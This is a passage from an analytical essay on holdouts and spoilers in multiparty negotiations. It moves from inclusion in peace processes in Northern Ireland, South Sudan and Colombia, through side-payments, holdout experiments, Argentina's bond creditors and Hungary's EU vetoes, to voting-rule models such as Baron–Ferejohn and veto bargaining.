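Those who invite a group to talks assume that it will act as one. In *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham (2013) collected annual data on the internal structure of self-determination movements and found that more divided movements were much more likely to be involved in civil war. She argues that division makes it harder for a movement to commit itself and for others to know what it wants.

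Suppose the fifth party in the example has two factions, each of which gets 5 without a deal. Its leader signs for 20 but keeps 16 for his own faction. The party's total payoff doubles, but the other faction gets only 4 and would be better off fighting on. The other four parties may conclude that they bought off the wrong people, or that the leader cheated them. They could reduce this risk by writing the division of jobs and money within the party into the agreement.

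A faction may also oppose a deal that would benefit its movement because a rival would get the credit. If an agreement would make the movement's leader unbeatable, his rivals may prefer that he fail. Raising the movement's total share won't help in that case and could make the rivals more desperate. Giving them their own role in the talks might help, but it would also weaken the leader, whose signature the other parties need.

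According to *Peace for Our Time*, the government and rebels who sign a power-sharing agreement usually avoid another large war, but often excluded groups keep fighting, splinter factions turn on their old comrades and new movements appear. A signatory can therefore keep its word while some of its former fighters go back to war. Nilsson, for example, counts the main organization of the Moro National Liberation Front as having kept the peace, although a faction later fought the Philippine government. Her main analysis also leaves out groups that appear after the signing, but including them barely changed the result for overall peace.

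### Sufficient inclusion

The peace researchers John Darby and Roger Mac Ginty proposed a middle course that they called *sufficient inclusion*, drawing on South Africa's transition from apartheid. Talks should include every actor that represents a significant part of its community, along with every actor that can destroy an agreement. (South Africa's related rule for making decisions, sufficient consensus, concerns how many of those present must agree.)

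The first condition gives a seat to an unarmed party with many voters, because the agreement would lack support without it. The second gives one to a small militia that could bring the agreement down. The second is hard to apply, because almost any armed group can do some damage. Suppose that four main parties are negotiating a deal worth 40 to them, and that seating a militia would add nothing to the joint gains and cause a delay that loses them 5. If the militia has a 5% chance of wrecking the deal, removing that danger is worth only 2, so they should leave it out and spend the money on security. They should consider a seat only if the chance is above 12.5%, or higher still once the militia asks for a share.

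Pospisil (2014), in *Ein unschöner Frieden* ("an unlovely peace"), also argues for a threshold, drawing on peace processes in Colombia, the Philippines, and Sudan and South Sudan. He treats a peace process as the formal side of an informal bargain among a country's elites, and argues that large-scale war is unlikely while every important elite has a place in that bargain that it doesn't want to risk. Up to a point, he argues, more participants make the bargain sturdier, but beyond that they make it more vulnerable to shocks. He rejects both the common assumption that legitimacy always rises with the number of participants and the opposite rule that smaller talks are always easier.

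This is plausible, but Pospisil doesn't say where the threshold lies. He acknowledges that his approach can explain only afterwards why a process worked or failed, and that nobody has yet turned it into a practical method. Mediators can't use it to decide whether the seventh group should get a seat, but it does help them ask the better question of whether the informal bargain could survive without that group.

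A party can also take part without a full seat. The peace researcher Thania Paffenholz led a comparison of 40 peace processes between 2011 and 2015, from which she identified seven ways for women and other groups to take part. These include a place at the table, observer status, consultations, commissions and public votes. She distinguishes being present from having influence, since a delegation can attend talks for years without changing the text of the agreement.

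These lesser roles suit a likely spoiler best when its objection is narrow. An observer learns what the others are planning and can raise fears about its own safety before the text is final, but cannot block the text. A group that wants ministries or exclusive power will get neither from a consultation. Some of these roles also create new vetoes, as in 2016, when Colombian voters narrowly rejected the government's agreement with the FARC in a referendum and the negotiators had to revise it.

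When the others do leave a dangerous group out, they still need a plan for it, which the Arusha Accords lacked for Rwanda's CDR.

### Conditions for entry

Instead of judging what a party wants, the others can set a condition and let the party decide whether to meet it. Northern Ireland's *Mitchell Principles* are the best-known example. In January 1996, an international body under the former US senator George Mitchell proposed six commitments for any party that wanted to join all-party talks. A party had to accept:

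- democratic and exclusively peaceful means of resolving political issues
- the total disarmament of all paramilitary organizations
- verification of that disarmament by an independent commission
- a ban on using or threatening force to influence the negotiations, and opposition to anyone else who did so
- the outcome of the talks, which it could try to change only by peaceful means
- an end to "punishment" killings and beatings, and steps to prevent them

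These conditions can show which parties want a settlement. A party that wants one gives up relatively little by accepting them, while one that plans to bargain by bombing would lose its main tool. Any party can promise to comply, though, so acceptance reveals little unless someone checks compliance and suspends parties that break the conditions.

The ban on force also lowers what a party can demand after it joins. In the example, the fifth party can ask for up to 40 when it has an even chance of wrecking the others' deal, but only 20 if it really gives up that option. This may be the ban's most useful effect, and it explains why an armed group resists the ban even when it wants peace. The group needs something in return, such as a guarantee of its safety or a promise that the talks will cover its main demands.

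In Northern Ireland, that threat remained when the talks began. The British government had wanted the IRA to begin disarming before its political ally, Sinn Féin, could join. Mitchell's group concluded that the paramilitaries would not disarm first and suggested disarmament during the talks instead. Sinn Féin was still outside when the talks began in June 1996, because the IRA had ended its ceasefire that February. The IRA declared another ceasefire in July 1997, and Sinn Féin accepted the principles and joined in September. The two governments suspended Sinn Féin for a few weeks in early 1998 after the police linked the IRA to two killings. The parties reached the Good Friday Agreement that April, but the IRA did not finish disarming until 2005.

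In practice, a party could stay in the talks only if its allies stopped killing people. The brief suspension punished a violation without making exclusion permanent. It might have worked less well with a party that cared little about its seat.

Even under this arrangement, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) left the talks in 1997 and campaigned against the agreement. It later became the largest unionist party and in 2007 entered a government with Sinn Féin, after further negotiations had changed some of the terms. A party that stays outside can therefore join later, but perhaps only once it has the votes to demand changes. The DUP opposed the agreement through elections, so its example is weak evidence of what an armed group would do.

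Entry conditions can also be used to block talks. A government that doesn't want to negotiate can demand something it knows the other side will refuse, such as the surrender of all weapons on the first day, and then blame the other side for staying away. Conditions are harder to abuse this way if they apply equally to all parties and someone other than the main rivals decides who has met them.

### South Sudan: opening an agreement to latecomers

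South Sudan shows how hard it can be to add parties to an agreement others have already signed. In July 2013, President Salva Kiir abandoned what his supporters called a "big tent", in which all the important factions shared in the state's patronage. Civil war followed within months. Pospisil sees this as support for his view that wars begin when an elite loses its place in the informal bargain. The sequence fits this view, but the split may have been a symptom of a conflict already under way.

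A 2018 peace agreement made Kiir's main rival, Riek Machar, first vice president, but several armed groups did not sign it. In May 2024, Kenya began hosting talks, called Tumaini (Swahili for "hope"), to bring in these groups. Within a week, the participants signed a declaration renouncing violence. By mid-July, they had agreed on eight protocols covering matters such as a ceasefire, security and humanitarian access.

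Machar's movement, the SPLM-IO, pulled out the next day. It objected that the new text would replace the 2018 agreement, which had given it its position in the government. The holdout groups did want the new agreement to override the old one. A South Sudanese civil society leader called the withdrawal a delaying tactic and a breach of the declaration the SPLM-IO had signed in May.

Both descriptions may be accurate, and the five-party example shows why. Suppose that four parties have signed a deal worth 80, with 20 for each, but expect only 15 each because an outsider may wreck it. If they admit the outsider to a new deal worth 100 and give it 30, they keep 70, which is 10 more than the 60 they expected. But if the new draft gives three of them 20 each and the fourth only 10, the fourth gets less than the 15 it expected and will refuse, so bringing in a possible spoiler has turned a signatory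 into a blocker. To prevent this, the parties can guarantee existing shares before they negotiate new ones, or compensate whoever loses most.

The SPLM-IO's fears about its position proved well founded, whatever part the Tumaini talks played in what followed. In March 2025, the authorities placed Machar under house arrest, and in September they charged him with murder and treason. He had been inside the agreement for more than six years, but neither his seat nor his high office protected him from a stronger partner. Holdout groups that watched this had less reason to believe signing would make them safe.

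### Colombia: negotiating with everyone at once

Colombia's government took inclusion further than most. President Gustavo Petro's Total Peace policy, which Congress passed into law in 2022, allowed negotiations with guerrillas and criminal gangs at the same time. Organized armed groups could hold political talks and aim for a peace agreement, while criminal groups could discuss only the terms of their surrender to the courts. By mid-2024, seven sets of talks were under way.

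Under the law, much depended on how the government classified each group. The law created a high-level body to make these classifications, but the body never met, and in practice the High Commissioner for Peace decided. The law also denied the status of organized armed group to groups made up of former FARC members, yet the government opened political talks with some of them. When the government has discretion over classification, an armed gang has good reason to adopt a political programme and ask to be treated as an insurgency.

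Separate talks also interfered with one another. The ELN, which had stayed out of the 1991 agreement, accepted a year-long ceasefire, its first of that length. The government then recognized a south-western faction of the ELN, Comuneros del Sur, as an independent group and opened regional talks with it. The ELN's talks stalled, mainly because of this decision, and the government suspended them after an attack in Arauca killed at least three soldiers and wounded more than 25. Dealing separately with the faction may have reduced violence in its region. But it also showed other commanders that they could get their own talks by leaving the ELN, and it gave the ELN's leadership a reason to refuse further cooperation.

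Another group, the Estado Mayor Central, split after the government partly lifted a ceasefire with it. One faction kept negotiating and the other went back to fighting. The split reduced the number of fighters opposed to the talks, but it left the government facing one more armed group.

Groups outside a truce can also gain from it. In the city of Quibdó, a truce with local gangs ended after a much larger organization, the Clan del Golfo, expanded its influence there. The government had made only exploratory contacts with the Clan. A group that stops fighting may leave territory to those that don't, which raises the no-deal payoff of whoever signs last. A government that negotiates with many groups therefore needs to protect the areas where it has made truces or time the truces so that rivals stop together.

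By June 2025, only 19% of Colombians thought Total Peace was going well, and more than 70% thought it was off track. These figures measure public confidence, not violence, and they don't show that a narrower policy would have done better. Pospisil had found in his earlier comparison that peace processes tended to last about as long as the administration that ran them, since a new president rarely takes over the old one's role in the talks. Petro's term ended in August 2026, and the unfinished talks then depended on whether his successor would stand by Petro's offers.

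## Do side-payments reward obstruction?

When the other parties need a blocker's consent, they can try to buy it. If an agreement creates a surplus, those who gain from it can compensate a party that would otherwise lose and still be better off. Economists associate this idea with Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely over a harm, such as the one a steel mill does to a nearby laundry, should reach an efficient outcome.

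In the example of five parties who can create 100 together and get 10 each without a deal, suppose that another group has promised the fifth party 30. It will refuse an equal share of 20, but the other four can raise its share to 35 and keep 65 between them, 25 more than they would get without a deal. If they refused to pay on principle, the five parties would together lose the 30 that the deal adds. A town that accepts a waste site in return for a new school is in much the same position as the fifth party, and few people would call the school a reward for obstruction.

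A side-payment can reward obstruction when the fifth party's no-deal payoff is only 10. That party would gain from the equal split, but it may get the same extra 15 by refusing.

### One chance in three

Suppose that blocking costs the fifth party 5 in lost time and goodwill. If the others pay, it signs for 35, and if they don't, it gives in and signs for 20. After subtracting the 5, it ends up with 30 or 15, compared with 20 for signing at once. If p is the chance that the others pay, blocking is worthwhile when:

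15p > 5, so p > 1/3

In general, the threshold is the cost of blocking divided by the extra payment. An extra payment of 25 would lower it to one in five, and a blocking cost of 10 would raise it to two in three. A party that loses nothing by delay will try even if the chance of payment is tiny. The other parties can therefore encourage obstruction without paying every time. With the original figures, blocking is still profitable on average if a mediator pays off only four blockers in ten, even though the mediator may look firm.

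Other parties can see this too. If the others raise every blocker's share to 35, the parties that never blocked cover the whole bill:

| Parties that block and receive 35 | Left for the rest | Share of each party that did not block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 65 | 16.25 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | −5 | no deal possible |

With two blockers, the other three get no more than they would without a deal. If three parties hold out for 35, the agreement fails, although all five would have gained from an equal split.

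Parties in later negotiations may also copy the blocker, and other people may have to pay for it. By paying the fifth party 35 instead of walking away, the other four gain 25. Suppose ten similar negotiations follow, and the payment raises the chance of a new blocker in each by 20 percentage points. If each blocker costs 15, the expected cost is 10 × 0.2 × 15, or 30. The four would therefore do better to walk away now if they will be at the table each time, but they have no reason to count the 30 if others will be there instead. A mediator whose mandate ends next year similarly has little reason to count it.

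An announcement by the four that they never pay won't deter the fifth party if it expects them to choose 65 over 40 once it has blocked. A refusal deters only if the blocker believes that the chance of payment is below one in three. It will believe this if the others have a good alternative. For instance, if they could create 80 without it, they would never give it more than 20. Parties that negotiate often can also build a reputation for refusing, just as a flexible bargainer pretends to be stubborn, but to do so they have to let some good deals fail. A law that forbids payment is even more convincing. However, a believable refusal also prevents a deal with a party that really needs 30.

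### When promises change the game

Coase's argument seems to imply that parties who can promise each other money will reach an efficient result. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) shows that this need not happen, even when everyone is fully informed and contracts cost nothing to write. In the paper's model, players first announce binding promises of the form "if you do this, I will pay you that", then choose their actions.

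In one of their examples, two neighbours, Ann and Bob, can each contribute one unit to something both will use, such as a drain. Contributing costs 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each neighbour, and a second is worth 3 more. If both contribute, each ends up with 2. If only one does, the contributor loses 1 and the other gains 4. Each therefore does better by not contributing, whatever the other does. Without side-payments, neither contributes and both get nothing.

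Under Coase's remedy, each would promise the other 2 for contributing. Neither would then gain by holding back, and both could end up with 2. But if Bob has made that promise, Ann can do better than match it. She can promise him 1.1 for every unit that *either* of them contributes. Having to pay him for her own unit makes contributing unattractive to her, which cancels the effect of Bob's offer. Bob then contributes alone, because her 1.1 slightly more than covers the 1 he would otherwise lose. Ann ends up with 2.9 and Bob with 0.1, a total of 3 instead of the 4 they could have had.

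Either neighbour could get almost 3 by being the only one to make promises. They can't both get 3, because together they can create at most 4, so Jackson and Wilkie find that every equilibrium in this example is inefficient. With different payoffs, cooperation could last. If joint contributions paid each neighbour 3, a lone contributor got 0 and joint inaction paid 1 each, neither could gain by manipulating the other. Promises can also undermine cooperation that would have happened without them. In another of their examples, two players would accept 2 each if they couldn't make promises, but when they can, each tries to steer the game towards an outcome that pays it 3 and the other nothing.

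The results are more encouraging for three or more players. If some outcome gives everyone at least as much as an equilibrium of the original game, side-payments can support it. This works because a player can commit to avoiding an action by promising to pay each of the others a large sum if it takes that action. With two players, the other can cancel the promise by offering to pay the same sum back. With three, a player who wanted to cancel it would have to pay back both sums but would receive only one.

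This doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because every equilibrium of the original game survives, including the bad ones. Jackson and Wilkie also assume that players don't form coalitions. If they could, all the players except one could jointly cancel the remaining player's promises, which would bring back much of the trouble of the two-player case.

A blocker could use the same device. The fifth party might promise to pay each of the other four 100 if it ever signs for less than 35. None of the four could release it alone, because that party would have to give back 400 and would receive only 100. They could release it together, since they would receive the 400 they had to return. The model lets parties promise money they don't have, which real negotiators can't credibly do, but side-payments can evidently help a party commit itself to obstruction as well as help the others end it.

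Jackson and Wilkie suggest some ways around these problems. An outsider with no stake can hold deposits, which gives two parties the advantages of having a third. The parties can also sign an exclusive contract that forbids further promises. The timing of promises may matter too, although Jackson and Wilkie expect it to make little difference. *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that one kind of efficiency is more common when two players make promises in turn than when they make them simultaneously.

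### Buying land in the laboratory

Economists can't determine from theory how often people hold out or how much they gain by it, but they have studied both questions in laboratory games where a buyer needs several plots of land and each owner can refuse to sell.

Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, ran six versions of a bargaining game, varying the bargaining rules, the number of rounds and the cost of delay. Holding out was common under all the rules and, on average, raised the earnings of those who did it. Both sides made tougher opening demands when they knew more rounds would follow, and softer ones when delay was costly. When players had several rounds, nearly all the sales eventually went through, so these groups did better overall than those with a single round, even after paying for the delay.

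Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2016) reviewed earlier studies with several rounds and found that between 0% and 41.4% of negotiations failed, with an average of 8.7%. This average may exaggerate the problem, because in most of the studies sellers got nothing for keeping their land, so holding out for a high price was the only way they could earn anything.

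In their own experiment, Winn and McCarter gave each of two sellers a private value for keeping a plot. The buyer needed both plots, and everyone's earnings shrank as the talks went on. Delay and failed purchases destroyed 18.1% of the available surplus, but the sellers caused only part of this loss. They rejected a profitable offer in 22.6% of cases, while 60% of the buyers' final offers were lower than the offer that would have earned the buyer the most. A buyer who complains of holdouts may therefore just be offering too little.

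Winn and McCarter also tried two remedies. In one, the buyer could buy a less valuable plot instead. In the other, the buyer could force a sale through eminent domain, the state's power of compulsory purchase, and both sides could spend money to influence the price.

| Version | Surplus lost | Profitable offers that sellers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative for the buyer | 18.1% | 22.6% |
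| A less valuable substitute plot | 11.5% | 6.7% |
| Compulsory purchase | 18.6% | 4.3% |

Compulsory purchase nearly ended holdout but saved nothing overall. The players wasted money fighting over the price, and some owners had to sell land that was worth more to them than to the buyer. Having even a poor substitute for the land worked better, which suggests that the other parties should develop an alternative to the blocker's consent before deciding how much to pay for that consent. In *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl*, Swope, Schmitt and colleagues (2009) also found that competition reduced both holdout and the total price. Making delay costly reduced holdout too, but left both buyers and sellers with less.

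In an experiment with one buyer and two sellers, selling last was less of an advantage than theory implies. In theory, the last owner should get the best price when a developer can't recover what she has already paid. *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem* (Swope, Wielgus and colleagues, 2011) compared contracts of this kind with contingent ones, which take effect only if every owner sells. According to its abstract, any advantage went to the first seller to bargain, and only under the non-contingent contracts. Cadigan and colleagues report that those contracts also led to more delay and more failed agreements. The game had two sellers, full information and no cost of delay, so it was much simpler than most real land deals and doesn't show that late sellers never profit.

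Contingent contracts make agreement easier, but they may not make it cheaper. In *Holdout*, Collins and Isaac (2012) found large losses from holdout. Contingent contracts helped the players agree but did not leave buyers significantly better off. In the contingent version, one buyer had 12 minutes to sign up four sellers, who could also chat. In the online appendix, they report that sellers coordinated more often when contracts were contingent, and that much of that talk was about who would sell last. They speculate that sellers were more willing to act together because these contracts let them split the earnings more equally. The contracts protect the buyer from being stuck with three useless plots, but the sellers can still demand most of the gain.

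These experiments show that sellers can gain by holding out. The main worry about side-payments is that people will block more often after seeing someone else get paid, and the experiments don't show that. Laboratory sellers also don't face anything like the risks of a party that starts a war.

### Ministries for rebels

Peace agreements often give armed groups public office. Tull and Mehler (2005) argue in *The hidden costs of power-sharing* that this has helped spread insurgency in Africa. They point to two outside influences. Western donors supported democracy inconsistently, so leaders had less to hope for from elections, and armed movements gained much more international standing after 1989. Both gave would-be leaders reason to seek state power by violence, and power-sharing deals meant to end wars showed them what they could gain. Under such a deal, a commander with 2,000 fighters may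 become a minister while an opposition politician with 5% of the vote gets no office.

The prospect of office may have drawn new armed groups into the conflict in Ivory Coast in 2002. A rebel movement seized the north in September and entered talks with the government. Two more groups appeared in the west that November, during the talks, and the agreement of January 2003 provided for a government that included all three. But Liberia's president, Charles Taylor, supported the western groups for his own reasons, so it is hard to know how much the prospect of office mattered.

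Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie present evidence in favour of power-sharing in *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), a study of 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. Some settlements shared only political power, while others also divided control of territory, the army or the economy. The more of these areas a settlement covered, the more likely the peace was to last. A party that shares control of the army has less reason to fear that its former enemies will use the army against it, so power-sharing can work as a guarantee as well as a side-payment.

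The two findings could both be true, because they concern different people. Hartzell and Hoddie study whether peace lasts after a settlement, while Tull and Mehler worry about what other would-be rebels learn from it. Suppose power-sharing reduces the chance that the signatories return to war from 50% to 30%, but raises the chance of a new rebellion from 10% to 20% in the same country and in each of three neighbours. The expected number of wars falls by 0.2 among the signatories but rises by 0.4 from new rebellions, a net increase of 0.2. If the risk of a new rebellion rose only in the same country, the total would fall by 0.1.

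Nobody has measured these numbers well. In *The Local Arena of Power Sharing*, Mehler and Tull count some form of power-sharing between incumbents and rebels in 18 of the 19 peace accords signed in Africa between 1999 and 2008. That shows how widely would-be rebels could expect a share of office, but it leaves only one accord without power-sharing for comparison. A better test would be whether new rebellions become more common after a power-sharing agreement than in similar countries with no such agreement nearby.

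Hartzell and Hoddie's result has a selection problem too. Parties that already intend to keep the peace may find it easier to agree on detailed power-sharing, in which case the detail is a sign of their commitment and not its cause.

Selection can also make payment look worse than it is, because mediators tend to pay the blockers that could do the most damage. Suppose dangerous groups return to war 60% of the time without payment and 45% of the time with it, while mild groups return 20% of the time. If mediators pay only the dangerous groups, payment will look harmful because the paid groups return to war more often than the unpaid ones, even though it cut the paid groups' relapse rate by a quarter.

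RENAMO settled in Mozambique, while UNITA fought on in Angola after an offer of power-sharing. Comparing the two cases can't isolate the effect of what outsiders offered, because the rebels also differed in strength.

### Argentina's holdout creditors

Sovereign debt shows more clearly what a holdout earns, because creditors with similar claims make different choices. In 2001, Argentina stopped paying on more than $80 billion of bonds. In 2005 and 2010, holders of about 93% of the debt exchanged their bonds for new ones worth, by common estimates, around 30 cents on the dollar. The rest refused, including investment funds that had bought bonds cheaply to claim the full amount in court. The best known of these funds was NML Capital, part of Elliott Management.

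These creditors couldn't stop the others from accepting, but they became blockers through a clause in the old bonds that promised equal treatment. A New York judge, Thomas Griesa, ruled that Argentina could not pay the holders of the new bonds unless it also paid the holdouts in full. In June 2014, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal, and at the end of July the country defaulted again.

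In 2016, a new government settled with the four largest holdout funds for about $4.65 billion, roughly 75% of everything they claimed, including interest. Argentina then returned to the bond market and borrowed $16.5 billion, partly to pay the settlements.

The holdouts plainly did better than the 30 cents on the dollar that the other creditors had accepted, but how much better is disputed. They had waited more than a decade, paid for years of litigation and risked getting nothing. Meanwhile, the creditors who accepted had received interest and payments linked to Argentina's growth. Estimates put Elliott's profit at many times its investment, but they depend on what it paid for the bonds.

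People also disagree about whether the funds did anything wrong. Critics say the funds bought claims on a bankrupt country to profit from everyone else's sacrifice. Defenders answer that the funds asked only for what the contracts promised, and that governments would default more readily if nobody enforced such contracts. On this view, the payment discouraged misconduct by governments.

In 2020, four years after settling with the main holdout funds, Argentina restructured about $65 billion of foreign bonds, and the new terms covered 99% of them within months. This would probably have been harder if the settlement had simply taught creditors to hold out. But most of the bonds contained collective action clauses, which let a large majority of creditors bind the rest, so creditors may have been just as willing to hold out as before but less able to.

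### Hungary's vetoes and EU money

Many European Union decisions need the consent of every member state, so a single government can veto them. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary did so repeatedly while the EU was withholding money from the country over corruption and the independence of its courts. Critics accused the EU of paying him to drop his objections. The dates and sums are public, but it is harder to establish that the EU released money in exchange for his consent.

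In December 2022, EU governments suspended €6.3 billion for Hungary, less than the €7.5 billion the European Commission had proposed. They also approved Hungary's plan for €5.8 billion in recovery grants, subject to reforms. In the same round of negotiations, Hungary dropped its opposition to an €18 billion loan for Ukraine and to a minimum tax on large companies.

A year later, on 13 December 2023, the Commission decided that Hungary had met the conditions on judicial independence and gave it access to about €10.2 billion. The next day, Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. He then vetoed a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine, but gave way at a meeting on 1 February 2024. The published conclusions of that meeting provided for a yearly debate on the aid and a possible review, but no new money for Hungary.

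The Commission said that Hungary had passed the required judicial reform in May 2023 and that the Commission was legally obliged to assess the result. The European Parliament did not think Hungary had done enough, and in March 2024 it took the Commission to the EU's Court of Justice. In February 2026, an advocate general, whose advice does not bind the Court, recommended that the judges annul the Commission's decision.

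Even if the release was unlawful, the Commission may have misjudged the reforms rather than bought a vote. The timing suggests a trade, and one of Orbán's advisers had publicly linked the frozen money to the aid for Ukraine that December. But Hungary had also changed its laws, which was the purpose of the conditions. In early 2024 the Commission cleared the way for far larger sums for Poland, where a new government had promised judicial reforms it had not yet been able to pass. Poland wasn't threatening a veto at the time, so the Commission can be lenient for other reasons.

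The appearance of a trade may influence other governments as much as whether one took place. If their costs and gains resemble those in the example, they have a reason to try a veto when they think it has more than a one-in-three chance of releasing money. Orbán's veto of the aid for Ukraine may have lowered their estimate of that chance, since he later gave way without a visible payment.

### Paying without inviting more obstruction

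The usual safeguard is to pay in instalments, and only for performance. The other four might pay the fifth party its extra 15 in five instalments of 3, each after it has carried out a step of the agreement. If it stops after two or three steps, they lose 6 or 9 rather than 15. A blocker that fears the others will cheat may want an outsider to hold the money, as in Jackson and Wilkie's use of deposits.

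Instalments protect the payers from a party that takes the money and breaks its word, but they do little to discourage blocking. A party that blocks, gets the promise of 15 and then keeps its word still ends up with 10 more than if it had signed at once, and the next party can expect the same reward. Payment on performance also depends on an honest judge of the performance, which is what the European Parliament and the Commission are arguing about.

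*Equal terms for all* address the incentive to block directly. Suppose the five agree that any increase for one party applies to everyone. Raising the fifth party's share to 35 would then require 175, which is more than they have. The others can credibly refuse because they can't afford to give in, so blocking is no longer profitable. But the rule also stops them from helping a party with good reason to ask for more. If the fifth party really has an offer of 30 elsewhere, everyone would have to get at least 30, for a total of 150, and the deal would fail even though it has a surplus of 30.

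Argentina tried a version of this in the bonds it issued in 2005 and 2010, promising that if it voluntarily made a better offer to the holdouts, it would extend the offer to everyone who had accepted its earlier terms. The government cited this clause in 2014 as a reason not to settle, although lawyers disagreed about whether obeying a court order would count as a voluntary offer. The clause expired at the end of that year, and Argentina settled 14 months later.

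If a promise of equal terms expires, a holdout may wait for the expiry date and then collect an extra payment. Suppose blocking costs the holdout 5 a year and the extra payment is 15. A holdout that is sure of being paid afterwards will wait out a two-year promise, which costs it 10, but not a four-year one, which costs it 20. The promise therefore has to last longer than a holdout can profitably wait.

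A *formula fixed in advance* can allow for real differences in what parties need. Before anyone takes a position, the five could agree to give each party its no-deal payoff plus an equal share of the surplus. If the fifth party can get 30 elsewhere and the others 10 each, the surplus is 30, so the fifth gets 36 and the others get 16 each. Refusing to sign wouldn't change these amounts.

A party can gain by lying about its no-deal payoff. A fifth party with a no-deal payoff of 10 should get 20 under this formula, but it gets 36 if the others believe its no-deal payoff is 30. The parties therefore need evidence, such as a rival's written offer or an independent valuation. Where no such evidence exists, *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem* argues that no scheme can solve the problem if it balances its own budget and leaves everyone free to refuse. The paper proposes making people state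 their claims to the person who would bear the cost, since many dislike lying to an identifiable victim. Its experiment, on a simplified holdout problem, suggests that this can be part of a solution. The approach seems more promising for neighbours than for a warlord or a hedge fund.

The others can also reward the parties that agree. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment in which owners who agreed to sell received a *refund bonus* if the project failed because too few others agreed. Owners who expect a project to fail normally have no reason to agree, but the bonus gives them one, so a general refusal is no longer an equilibrium. By the second half of the sessions, sales were 35% higher with the bonus than without it, and projects reached the required number of sellers nearly twice as often.

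In the running example, an outside sponsor could promise that if the deal fails, every party that signed will receive 2. After a failure, a party that signed would then get 12 and one that refused would get 10. If all five signed, the sponsor would pay nothing. The laboratory game was an easier case, because it needed several owners to accept but not necessarily all of them. When every signature is essential, a bonus of 2 won't win over a party that expects an extra 15 for holding out, or one that prefers no deal. If a single party refused, the sponsor would owe the other four a total of 8 and there would still be no agreement.

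## Can voting rules stop one party from blocking?

The parties can agree on a voting rule under which one refusal no longer stops an agreement, whereas paying a blocker leaves its veto in place. Suppose that each of five parties has a 5% chance of blocking a given agreement, whatever the others do. Under unanimity, the agreement fails if anyone blocks it, which happens about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). If four of the five votes are enough, it fails only when at least two parties block it, which happens about 2% of the time.

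| Number of parties | Failure rate under unanimity | Failure rate if four-fifths must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 40% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.3% |

Under unanimity, every extra party is another chance of a refusal. Under a four-fifths rule, a larger group can also absorb more refusals.

The second column assumes that parties block independently. If two of the five always vote the same way, the four-of-five rule fails 5.7% of the time instead of 2.3%, because the pair can block together. The table also assumes that parties make the same offers and accept the same terms under either rule, which is unlikely.

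### The price of a vote

The standard model of bargaining under a voting rule, published by the political economists David Baron and John Ferejohn in 1989, extends Rubinstein's game to more than two parties. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of laboratory tests, describes its steps. A randomly chosen party proposes how to divide a pie of size 1, and everyone votes on the proposal. If it gets enough votes, the game ends. Otherwise the pie shrinks and the process repeats with a new random choice of proposer.

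Take five equal parties and a pie that loses 10% of its value after each failed vote. Before the draw, all five are in the same position, so each expects a fifth of whatever the group divides. A party that helps to vote down a proposal can therefore expect a fifth of 0.9, or 0.18. It will accept any offer of at least that much, which makes 0.18 the price of a vote. The proposer buys as many votes as the rule requires and keeps the rest:

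| Votes needed | Votes the proposer buys | Proposer's share | Parties that get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 0.28 | 0 |

The first proposal passes under all three rules, so unanimity causes no delay in this model. Each party's expected payoff before the draw is also 0.2 under each rule, but the risk differs. Under majority rule, a party has a 20% chance of getting 0.64, a 40% chance of 0.18 and a 40% chance of nothing.

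A majority rule weakens a holdout. A party that demands 0.3 of the pie for its vote gets nothing, because the proposer can offer another party 0.18 instead. Under unanimity, the proposer needs every vote, so it can't replace the holdout. A majority can also leave out a party that prefers no deal, although that party can still waste a round when it becomes the proposer by making an offer nobody will accept. If that happens one time in five, the group loses about 2.4% of the pie on average, whereas under unanimity such a party would make the group lose all of it.

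These results hold only if nobody's behaviour depends on earlier rounds. If it does, shared expectations can sustain any division, as in Rubinstein's game with more than two parties. With five parties, this is possible if the pie keeps more than 87.5% of its value each round, according to *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011), a page of notes on the model. The example uses 90%, just above that threshold.

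### One party with a permanent veto

Some bodies decide by majority but give certain members a veto, as the UN Security Council does for its five permanent members. *Voting and Vetoing* (Winter, 1996) finds that members without a veto earn nothing in equilibrium.

The five-party example shows why. Suppose an agreement needs three votes, one of which must come from the first party. That party belongs to every winning coalition, while the other four compete for the two remaining places. Let V be the veto party's expected share before the draw and W the share of each of the others, so that V + 4W = 1. One time in five the veto party proposes, buys two votes at 0.9W each and keeps the rest. The other four times, someone else proposes and must pay it 0.9V. This gives:

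V = 0.2(1 − 1.8W) + 0.8 × 0.9V

The solution is V = 0.58 and W = 0.11. As waiting becomes cheaper, the veto party can refuse more comfortably, and its share approaches the whole pie:

| Value lost after each failed vote | Veto party's expected share | Expected share of each other party |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 58% | 11% |
| 1% | 93% | 2% |

The other four parties therefore do worse when only one party has a veto than under unanimity, where all five have a veto and each expects 20%. Winter studies two ways to limit the veto party's power: setting a deadline for the talks and adding members without a veto.

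The problem can grow when a committee meets repeatedly and each agreement stays in force until a new one replaces it. *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* finds that the veto player then ends up with almost all the resources, no matter how the parties divided them at the start. This takes longer if the veto player has less control over the agenda.

In the one-off game, a veto party that loses the right to propose can only refuse an offer and wait for the same offer from a smaller pie, so in theory it will accept a share of zero. Real parties are unlikely to accept so little, especially if they can announce demands of their own.

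### Voting rules in the laboratory

Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, compared groups of three with and without a veto player. The money shrank by either 5% or 50% after each failed vote. By the calculation above, the veto player should expect 84% of the money when it shrinks by 5% and 43% when it shrinks by 50%.

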